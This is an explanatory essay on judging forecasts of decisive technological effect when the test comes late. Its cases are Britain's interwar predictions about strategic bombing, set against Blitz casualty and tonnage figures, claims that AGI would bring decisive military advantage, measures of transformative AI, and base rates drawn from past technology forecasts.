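# How to test a forecast that a new technology will be decisive when the test comes late

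## What a forecast of decisive effect claims and why its test comes late

A forecast of decisive effect is a prediction that a new technology will settle a large outcome, such as a war, a rivalry between states or the course of an economy. This is a stronger claim than saying the technology will matter. Trucks and penicillin both mattered in the Second World War, but hardly anyone argues that either decided it.

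In 1917, the year German aeroplanes bombed London, a British government committee under Jan Smuts wrote that air attack on cities and industry might soon become the main form of war, leaving older kinds of fighting "secondary and subordinate". Britain spent the next two decades dreading and preparing for such a war, and its officials estimated the casualties. The test came after 1939. *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (Robertson, 1998), which quotes the committee, reports that the Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Germany by night on a massive scale and that the results were neither decisive nor what people had expected before the war.

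More than twenty years therefore passed between the forecast and the first observation that could properly count against it. Ministers could not wait that long, because they had to decide each year how many bombers to buy and whether to buy fighters instead. A deferred test is an observation that could show a forecast to be false, but that nobody can make until long after people must act on the forecast.

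### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a new weapon will win the next war is usually making four claims: the weapon will exist, it will work, armed forces will use it widely, and its use will be decisive. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the last can't be tested until the war.

Bombers existed by 1917, when Londoners could see them overhead. Whether they worked depended on how a force would reach the target area intact and how it would deliver the attack once there, two problems that Robertson treats as fundamental. Trials and exercises could have taught the RAF a good deal about both, but mostly did not, because the Air Staff (the RAF's central planning body) concentrated on the theory. The official historians, whom Robertson quotes, concluded that as late as 1939 the staff had little idea of the tactical problems its own plans raised. Wide use could be measured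 by counting squadrons. But no trial in 1930 could show whether a week of bombing would make a great power sue for peace.

Robertson writes that only a major war could really test the tactics as well as the theory, and it is true that no exercise reproduces an enemy who is shooting back. But peacetime trials can still provide strong evidence that a weapon will fail, because a crew that cannot find a town on a quiet training flight will not find it under fire. No training flight can show how a bombed population will behave.

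The claims also build on one another, because a weapon cannot be decisive unless it exists, works and reaches the people who are to use it. So a decisive effect can never be more probable than any of the earlier claims, and it is often much less probable. People can forget this after a successful demonstration. The German V-2 rocket flew and reached London, but it did not change the result of the war. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy, in a passage that The Dupuy Institute reproduces, held that fitting a new weapon into tactics and organisation has mattered much more than inventing it, however large the gain in killing power. If Dupuy is right, most of the uncertainty in such a forecast is about what happens well after the prototype.

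### Three causes of delay

In some cases nobody has built the technology yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a single system at least as capable as people across all intellectual work. The system Aschenbrenner has in mind could also overthrow the US government. No such system exists, so no army has fought with or against one.

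The quotation comes from a critic, Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, whose reply shows why it helps to keep the claims separate. Lindsay disputes that AGI will exist, putting the chance of it appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay also disputes that it would be decisive, arguing that machines can gather data, predict and shoot, but that the judgement guiding a military decision (what to want, what to risk, when to stop) remains a human function, and that war even with AI remains a costly way of bargaining. This second argument could succeed even if the first failed. A reader impressed by how fast AI has improved since Lindsay wrote has a reason to doubt the first argument but has learned little about the second.

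In other cases the technology exists and works, but too few people use it, or they have not used it for long enough. Today's AI is in this position in the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that the core models are improving rapidly and that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, citing the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. They also find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Its effect on national productivity looks small so far, its effect on jobs looks small and mixed, and the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before the current AI tools. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. The small effects so far are consistent with that forecast, because a technology that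 most firms barely use could not yet have shown large and lasting effects, whether or not they are coming.

Firms take time to buy a new technology and more time to benefit fully from it. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, explains the second delay in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*. Firms first fit a new tool into their old way of working, as when an office gave its arithmetic to a machine instead of a clerk, and this raises productivity only slightly. The larger gains come when somebody redesigns the business around the tool, which takes years of retraining and further investment. Blit gives the example of bookselling, where Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its stock, while Amazon redesigned the whole business around it.

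Finally, a technology can be in service before any occasion for the test arises. The RAF had bombers throughout the 1920s and most of the 1930s but no major war to use them in. Under its Ten-Year Rule, the British government even required the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. The Air Staff could not stage a substitute for war either. The historian Williamson Murray, whom Robertson cites, points out that peacetime planners prepare for a war at an unknown date, against an unknown opponent, in political conditions they cannot predict and amid violence they cannot reproduce.

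Several of these causes can delay the same test. In 1919 there were too few bombers to test the forecast, and no war to test it in. The plan for the peacetime RAF provided for only four squadrons in Britain beyond those assigned to the army and navy, and for no more than two of those four in the first year. The causes also end in different ways. Engineers may finish a machine, and it will spread with money and time, but a military test requires a war, which most people hope never to see.

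### Trenchard's memorandum and Howard's sailor

Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF as Chief of the Air Staff from 1919 to 1929, saw the problem at the start. In a memorandum of 14 August 1919, he wrote that the fighting had stopped before the independent air force had developed far enough to allow "sure deductions" about the value of independent operations, meaning bombing campaigns that an air force conducts by itself rather than in support of troops or ships. But he immediately added that there could be "no doubt" that Britain must prepare for long-distance attacks on an enemy's main source of supply and its naval ports.

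Preparing for something unproven can be sensible, and Robertson finds little in the passage to object to. The problem came later, when confidence in the forecast grew without more evidence. By December 1919, Trenchard was suggesting in a White Paper that the independent force might become "the predominating factor in all types of warfare" (printed in full in Grey, 1919, *The Future of The Royal Air Force*). According to Robertson, Trenchard's claims for the bomber became more extreme over the following years because he had to keep defending the RAF's existence against the army and navy. In the examination for candidates to the RAF's staff college, examiners looked for one answer, that the proper use of air power was an offensive against enemy morale. A motive of this kind does not make a forecast false, but until the forecast is tested, very little stops the people who make it from making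 stronger claims to suit their needs.

The British military historian Michael Howard compared armed forces in peacetime to a sailor navigating by dead reckoning, which means estimating a ship's position from its last known position, speed, heading and the time elapsed. The last war is the land the sailor has left, and errors add up as the ship travels further from it. Occasionally a small war gives the sailor a "fix", a direct check on position, by showing whether certain weapons and methods work. Howard warned that the fix is always doubtful. For most of the voyage the sailor continues in what Howard called "a fog of peace", which lifts, probably too late, to reveal rocks ahead.

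The RAF soon had evidence of this doubtful kind. Trenchard's August memorandum also argued that events in the Near East and India tended to show that air operations alone could be "practically decisive" against an enemy without aircraft. The RAF went on to police parts of the empire from the air, and the Air Staff took its successes there as proof of the bomber's power. But the people being bombed had almost no means of hitting back, as Malcolm Smith, another historian of the RAF, observed. Germany would have fighters, guns and bombers of its own, so these successes, though real, did not show what bombers could do against it.

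Howard's comparison is limited because a sailor knows that the coast is there and roughly how far away it is, while someone forecasting the effect of an unbuilt technology may know neither.

### Falsifiability, base rates and probability forecasts

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The Smuts committee wrote that the day "may not be far off" when air attack "may become" the principal operation of war, and no event in any year could contradict that. President Donald Trump's remark of 4 December 2026 about superintelligence (SI, his preferred term for AI) is bolder but no easier to check. "Whoever wins SI wins", he said, according to the transcript RealClearPolitics published as *Trump Warns* (2026). He gave no date, did not say what the winner wins, and offered no way to tell that someone has won SI apart from the victory it is supposed to bring.

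A forecast also can't be refuted if it covers every outcome. Lindsay makes this complaint about a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who wrote both that AI will become a key determinant of order in the world and that it is a destabilising force. Neither order nor disorder would then count against the forecast. Kissinger and his co-authors can reply that the danger they described comes from "unmanaged" AI, but this works only if they also say what managed AI would look like, so that a reader can tell afterwards whether AI was managed.

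A base rate is how often forecasts or events of the same kind have come true. As an invented example, if forecasters had predicted that each of twenty new weapons since 1850 would decide the next great war, and two of them did, the base rate would be 10%. A sensible forecast for the twenty-first weapon would start near 10% and move away from it only for reasons specific to that case. Most of the argument is then about which forecasts or events count as the same kind.

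A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A dry day does not show that forecast to be wrong, because the forecaster gave it a 30% chance. A record of many forecasts can reveal overconfidence, for example if it rains on only forty of the hundred days to which a forecaster gave 70%. This method works badly for forecasts of decisive effect, because they are few and their outcomes become known decades apart. Numbers are still useful in such forecasts. Lindsay's "approximately zero" for AGI by certain years is close to a proper probability forecast, and Lindsay risked being plainly wrong in a way that the Smuts committee never did.

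### Acting on AI before the effects are in

Governments and companies are now making very large commitments based on effects that nobody has observed. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) forecast that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and on that basis ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The order came with seven priority projects, more computing power and demands for access to data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The forecast gives a date but no way to measure the change, so in 2036 its defenders and critics could look at the same armed forces and both claim to be right.

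The economic forecast is just as large. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump, at a summit in November 2026, called superintelligence the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Researchers make a similar comparison when they define transformative AI as AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Companies are spending as if they expect a change on that scale. The research firm Capital Economics expects the biggest builders of data centres, including Amazon and Microsoft, to spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Goldman Sachs forecasts that spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property will reach an annual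 rate of $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of the US economy, by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

CBS News describes the productivity gains and profits that are supposed to repay this money as "largely unrealized for now". Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told the broadcaster that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to sustain spending at this level, and that he thinks they are very unlikely to earn that much. Others will disagree with Brown, but he has usefully named a quantity and a rough date. Waiting for complete evidence would also be a bet, and it could go badly for a country whose rivals did not wait. People therefore have to decide how much confidence a forecast deserves in the years before its test.

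An assessor first breaks the forecast into links, the separate claims that must all hold for the decisive effect to follow, and words each one so that it can fail. The assessor then sets a starting probability from the record of past technology forecasts. The next step is to work out when each piece of evidence should become available, allowing for the time that production, deployment and adaptation take, and to look for partial tests, which are early observations that check one link or a small version of the whole. A scenario with many dated predictions, such as AI 2027, can be graded on its early predictions while the later ones are still open, and there are ways to score probabilities before the true answer is known. The assessor then considers the awkward cases, in which a date slips, a test goes badly or the decisive test may never take place. Only after these steps is it reasonable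 to ask how much anyone can conclude before the test arrives.

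## Stating the forecast so that each part can fail

A forecaster writes the forecast as a chain of claims so that each one can fail. For most weapons there are five: the weapon works, factories produce it, armed forces deploy it, it has the stated effect, and opponents do not offset it. The forecaster gives each claim a number and a date, and marks the ones that somebody could check now.

Some forecasts multiply quantities, such as tons of bombs and deaths per ton, to get a total. Others multiply probabilities. If each of five links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole forecast has about a 33% chance of holding. It is easy to forget that each probability assumes the earlier links have held. A country that has managed to build a thousand working bombers can probably also train crews for them, so the first success makes the second more likely. Someone who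 judges each link on its own will tend to get too low a product, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by splitting the forecast into ever more links. The product is also too low if the effect could happen without one of the links. It is therefore best to keep the chain short and check whether the effect needs each link.

### The knock-out blow, multiplied out

In the 1930s many people in Britain feared a "knock-out blow", a sudden bombardment of London and other cities that would shatter the country in days or weeks, before it could mobilise. Brett Holman's book *The Next War in the Air* describes this belief as largely an orthodoxy by then, shared by pacifists and militarists. His blog post *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008) quantifies it using government estimates from about 1938 for a war starting in 1939. In an attack lasting 60 days, German bombers would drop 3,500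 tons on London in the first 24 hours and 700 tons on each day after that. Each ton would kill 24 people and seriously wound another 24.

- First day: 3,500 tons × 48 = 168,000 casualties
- Next 59 days: 59 × 700 tons × 48 = 1,982,400 casualties
- Total: 44,800 tons and 2,150,400 casualties, of whom 1,075,200 die

(A repost of the article calls the whole two million "fatalities", but only half of them are deaths.)

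The total is Holman's reconstruction. The Air Ministry spoke of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, and Holman, who extended this to 60 days, admits that it may well be too high. But officials made similar calculations. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of British social policy in the war, describes one in *The Expected Consequences* (Titmuss, 1950). To estimate the cost of compensating victims of air attack, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning, assumed in 1937 that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, the rate that officials then used, this implies 36,000 tons, or 600 a day. The dead are a third of the committee's casualties and half of Holman's, mainly because Holman left out the slightly injured.

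About 60,600 civilians in the United Kingdom died from enemy action in the whole war, according to Titmuss's appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*. In London, 20,083 civilians died in 1940 and 1941, the years of the Blitz. Holman's death total is about 54 times as large.

### Finding the bad number

Writing the forecast as a product lets us divide the error between its factors, but nobody knows exactly what weight of bombs the Germans dropped. Titmuss's appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* gives 8,200 metric tons for London in 1940–41. Britain had no complete bomb census at the time, so officials relied mostly on estimates of the number of German flights and guesses about the average load. German records, which the official historian Basil Collier tabulates in *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*,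 give 18,800 tons for the major night raids alone.

| | Forecast | Actual, British tonnage | Actual, German tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons on London | 44,800 | 8,200 | 18,800 |
| Deaths in London | 1,075,200 | 20,083 | 20,083 |
| Deaths per ton | 24 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Forecast tonnage too high by | | 5.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Forecast deaths per ton too high by | | 9.8 times | 22 times |

On either count, the forecast of deaths per ton accounts for more of the error than the forecast of tonnage. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss likewise blamed "chiefly" the casualty rate. But the gap could be narrower than it appears in the table. Titmuss also gives a rate of 3.7 deaths per ton for London in the first five months of 1941. By that figure, the forecast rate was 6.5 times too high, which is not much further off than the tonnage forecast.

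The bombing was also much slower than the forecast assumed. Collier's chapter *The Night Offensive Against London* gives monthly figures from German records that add up to about 13,600 tons in the 68 nights from 7 September 1940, or 200 tons a night. The most the Germans claimed to have dropped on London in one day was 1,184 tons, about a third of the 3,500 tons the Air Staff had thought possible.

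The Air Staff had at least built most of its tonnage estimate in steps that others could dispute. *The Expected Attack*, another of Titmuss's chapters, sets out these steps. In 1937 the staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by the spring of 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for the bombers that would attack France, then deducted more for British fighters and guns, bad weather and forced landings, which left 644 tons a day. The figure of 3,500 tons for the first day had a weaker basis, a special allowance for the Germans' supposed love of the "Kolossal".

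The casualty rate rested on very little evidence. The Air Staff derived it in 1924 from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, in which an estimated 21 tons of bombs caused 1,088 casualties. That is 52 per ton, which the staff rounded to 50. Titmuss pointed out that the official history of the air war put the tonnage nearer 24.5, that British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and that another 28 people had died or been injured in a rush for a shelter. With the higher tonnage and without those 158 people, the rate drops to about 38. It would also have fallen as the attack went on, because people would have left London and each bomb would have caused fewer casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from, but they still used it to calculate expected casualties.

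In March 1938, according to the reports that reached London, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department then raised its casualty rate to 72 per ton, made up of 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured. The split between serious and slight injuries was arbitrary. Holman's 48 is the sum of the dead and the seriously injured.

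### What officials could have checked before 1939

About the middle of 1939, the Home Office received figures for almost all of the war in Barcelona, covering 730 tons of bombs. They showed 17.2 casualties per ton, with 3.5 people killed and 13.7 injured. The actual rate in large British cities in 1940–41 was between 15 and 20. So the Home Office had nearly the right number before the Second World War began. Titmuss could not establish whether anyone passed it on to the other ministries or how they interpreted it.

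Using 3.5 deaths per ton in Holman's calculation, with nothing else changed, reduces the total from 1.08 million deaths to about 157,000. This is still nearly eight times the number who died in London, but it would have meant quite different plans. In a 1941 note quoted in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle, 2002), Churchill complained that the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000.

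Experiments could have helped as well, but the government had been unwilling to pay for research on high-explosive bombs, so officials knew little about what such a bomb did to a street. The tonnage was harder to check. British intelligence could try to count German bombers and factories, but it could not check how many bombers Germany would send, or when.

Some of the gap arose because the government believed the forecast and organised shelters and evacuation, which lowered the casualty rate. An assessor who looks only at the final death toll will count the effect of these precautions as forecasting error. This is a reason for forecasters to write down beforehand which precautions they are assuming for each number.

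A correct total can mislead in the same way. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on a typical English town, using Coventry as the example. A survey after the German raid on Coventry that November reportedly confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties exactly. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the number of bombs the scientists had assumed. If so, each bomb did about twice the harm expected, and the total was right only because two errors cancelled out, which could not be relied on to happen again.

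Beyond casualties, the forecast of a knock-out blow assumed that bombing on this scale would make Britain give in. This final step had the least evidence of all. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found hardly a hint that the fear of a collapse in morale rested on anything but instinct. Biddle finds that British and American airmen likewise paid little attention to how exactly bombing would make an enemy surrender.

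In 1938 a group of leading London psychiatrists put a number on their forecast, suggesting that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's casualty estimates, this meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months. That forecast could be compared with experience abroad. In May 1939 the Ministry of Health learned from Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona, that acute mental illness had not increased markedly there during the civil war. Barcelona's experience was better evidence than instinct, though it could not prove that Londoners' morale would stay firm, as it later did.

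The sum also left out homelessness. Each ton of bombs did more damage to houses than the government had expected, and the bombing drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian it killed. The authorities had issued a million burial forms by April 1939, but they were surprised by how many people lost their homes.

### Breaking up the claim of decisive military advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be decisive. Aschenbrenner compared the resulting military advantage to the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The predicted advantage would come from faster invention, as if an army had gone through the twentieth century's military technology in less than ten years.

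The comparison leaves open how much the winner gets. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks in 1991, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. A decisive strategic advantage usually means a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. A state could be sure of winning any conventional battle and still lack that advantage, because a rival with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have, can threaten terrible damage if pressed too hard.

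The table below shows one way to split the stronger claim into links. The dates follow from Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI would arrive around 2027 and superintelligence about a year later.

| Link | Version that can fail | What people can check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It works | By the end of 2028 an AI system far outperforms the best human teams at military research | How AI does on research tasks that take experts weeks |
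| Rivals stay behind | No rival state has an equal system before 2030 | How many months apart each country's best models reach the same test scores |
| Research speeds up | By 2030 military science advances ten times as fast as in 2024 | Progress in fields with a clear measure, such as the range at which sensors detect a submarine |
| Forces deploy the results | The leader has the new weapons in service, in quantity, before a rival catches up | How long new weapons now take to get from design to service |
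| The effect is decisive | The leader could defeat a nuclear-armed rival without suffering a nuclear attack | Parts of it, such as missile defence trials |

Making one link easier to satisfy can make another harder. In a passage of the AI 2027 scenario that Lindsay quotes, defence officials wonder whether a lead of only six months in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". A shorter lead is easier to get, but it leaves hardly any time to build ships or aircraft, so the advantage would have to come from software. Cyberattack therefore needs its own chain, one that mostly leaves out manufacturing. That chain is more likely to fail at its last link, because an opponent whose networks are down may still have missiles.

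OpenAI's *International Security* works through a case that bears on the research link and the last link. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as a century would have brought at the old rate. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. These submarines deter an attack only as long as an enemy cannot find them. OpenAI assumes the tenfold figure for the sake of discussion, but a navy could check it each year against detection ranges at sea, though outsiders would rarely see the results. Better science alone would not expose the submarines. An enemy would also have to build the sensors and spread them through the oceans while the US Navy worked on hiding its boats.

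Critics dispute different parts of the chain. Lindsay's near-zero probability applies to a single system that exceeds human ability in all areas. Lindsay notes that other definitions of AGI require less, some only human-level intelligence or economically relevant skills. Aschenbrenner's argument may not need the demanding version, since a system that excelled at weapons research but fell far short of humans in other areas would satisfy the first link in the table. Lindsay's practical warnings are harder to answer because they concern deployment. Lindsay expects armed forces to struggle with "baffling organizational complexity" as they accommodate AI, and to miscalculate because they expect too much of it.

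Aschenbrenner's record gives a little evidence about which links to trust. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the dated forecasts in the 2024 essay and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Computing and energy matter mainly for the first link. Whether a state keeps its lead and gets new weapons into service depends a good deal on politics.

### Choosing a measure of a large effect

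Economic forecasts that use the word "transformative" have the same problem. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution conveys the idea well but does not specify what to measure in 2040.

The statistician Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their broad impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). The Forecasting Research Institute uses the scale in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11%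 for level 10.

Whether these experts expect transformative AI depends on how we rank the Industrial Revolution, even if nothing about AI changes. They give a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's if it ranks with electricity, but 35% if it ranks with agriculture.

The same survey's question about AGI is far more exact. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Because the system must pass in every occupation, falling short in just one could delay a positive result for years. A forecaster could instead ask in what share of occupations AI passes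 the test, and track that number each year. Even a careful definition can be described inconsistently, as in a footnote to the same article, which presents the AGI question as asking when AI will beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Nobody is going to test an AI against leading professionals in every occupation, so the Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. A vote can settle a question that no instrument can measure, but it changes what people are forecasting. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that this is a question about the panel. Someone who is certain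 that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for "rapid" even though they see no chance of rapid progress. The Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

Economic growth can be judged without a vote, because government statisticians publish it, but choosing the threshold is difficult. Some economists write of "explosive growth", which could mean 5% a year or 50%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains the term only as growth significantly above recent trends. A forecaster might settle on 10% in any one year. Karger and colleagues asked economists what would follow if, by 2030, AI surpassed people in most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, with the share of adults in the labour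 force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. If they are right, a world in which machines do most things better than people would fall far short of the 10% threshold. Some readers will conclude that the economists lack imagination, and others that AI would not have been transformative after all. The threshold can't settle that disagreement, which is partly about what "transformative" means.

The narrowest questions are the easiest to settle. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. That would be strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but hardly any evidence that it will remake the economy, because AI can help with a famous proof while most firms barely use it.

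A question precise enough to settle may miss what the forecaster is claiming, and the broad claim itself may never get an answer that both sides accept. The best remedy is to keep the broad claim and agree beforehand on several precise results that will count for or against it. A forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2040 might name a growth rate, a fall in the share of people working and a share of occupations in which AI outperforms professionals, and accept that the forecast has failed if none of the three appears. A correct forecast is less likely to miss all three measures by chance than to miss a single one. Naming the measures in advance also makes it harder for the forecaster to claim success later by pointing to some other result.

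The 2026 survey of economic forecasts also shows how to ask for a separate forecast of each link. It asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI was by 2030, and then what the economy would look like in each case. The experts disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. More evidence of rapid progress will therefore settle only the smaller part of their dispute. If rapid progress does not come by 2030, their forecasts of its economic effects will remain untested.

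## Setting a starting probability from past technology forecasts

A base rate depends heavily on which past cases count as similar. Statisticians call this group a comparison class, or reference class.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had to choose a reference class when they graded old forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 the forecasters considered 21 states that might plausibly declare themselves nuclear powers. Three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so within 25 years, a base rate of 14%. If the class were all 200 or so states, the base rate would be 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but someone asking about Iran in 1988 should have started from 14%, because Iran, unlike most states, had a weapons programme.

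A base rate also applies to a particular period. If the risk is the same every year, a 14% chance over 25 years is about a 6% chance over ten. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), rather than the 100% found by adding up the yearly chances.

It is best to write down the rule for which past forecasts belong in the class before looking up any outcomes, because knowing how an awkward case ended makes it tempting to drop it. A narrow class resembles the new forecast more closely but contains fewer cases. With 21 cases, one more success raises the rate by about five percentage points. The outcome people counted in the past must also be the one the new forecast predicts, and this is the hardest condition to meet for forecasts of decisive effect.

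### How often the forecast device appeared

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to grade them. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that eight judges marked each forecast independently on a five-point scale, and a forecast passed if its average mark was at least "okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

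About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for years, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, in which case they were right about half as often as they expected. But he points out that their 45% success rate is hard to interpret, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. A list of safe predictions would have scored higher without showing more skill.

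Forecasts of military technology have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the year 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army technologists scored the statements in the fields they knew. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Partly correct statements received partial credit.

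The average mark was 0.76. If we count every statement that earned at least half marks as correct, 81% were correct, and 89% pointed to a promising line of research. In a later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

Accuracy varied widely by type of technology. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but forecasts about weapons fired at targets in direct view averaged only 0.50. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) gives 87% for information technologies as a whole and 65% for physical ones. The score for direct-view weapons is low partly because some of the nine forecasts contradicted each other. Two predicted lasers or electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and two others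 predicted that neither weapon would be available on any ground or air platform, so at most two of those four could be right. Even so, forecasts were more accurate for information technology, which matches Albright's result and matters for AI.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found much lower accuracy in a sample of about 300 forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti's account, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further. Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate overall. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but they were worse at predicting when, so someone who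 relies on expert opinion should trust the predicted event more than the predicted date.

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% comes from how the forecasts were graded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred no more than 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted year. Under that rule, a 1995 forecast that a device would appear in 2020 fails if the device appears in 2005, because that is too early, while Kott and Perconti would give the same forecast the top score.

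The success rate also depends on which documents the forecasts come from. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports that a philanthropic funder had chosen partly for their rigour. Of the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%. Trend extrapolation succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%, but nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research organisation.

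Mullins found that forecasts looking more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. The 30% rule may help explain this, because it allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three.

An assessor can therefore cite a published study for almost any starting probability between 14% and 80% that a forecast device will appear. The stricter figures are more suitable if the date is essential, as when a government must decide what to build by 2030, and the more generous ones if the device only needs to appear eventually.

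### The missing count of decisive technologies

If someone had predicted in 1920 that rockets would be able to hit London by 1945, Kott and Perconti would have given the forecast their highest score, although the V-2 was not decisive.

They deliberately left out effects, explaining that nobody can observe the impact of most military technologies without a sizeable war and that armies often wait for a need before they buy. They recommend that other researchers also grade whether a technology is ready, because its impact depends on market and competitive conditions as well. This is sensible for choosing research projects, but those conditions are a large part of what an assessor needs to know to forecast a decisive effect.

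Nobody seems to have published a count of how often technologies called decisive turned out to be decisive. The nearest substitute is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compares predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Success rates for predictions about technologies themselves are therefore best treated as upper limits for forecasts about effects.

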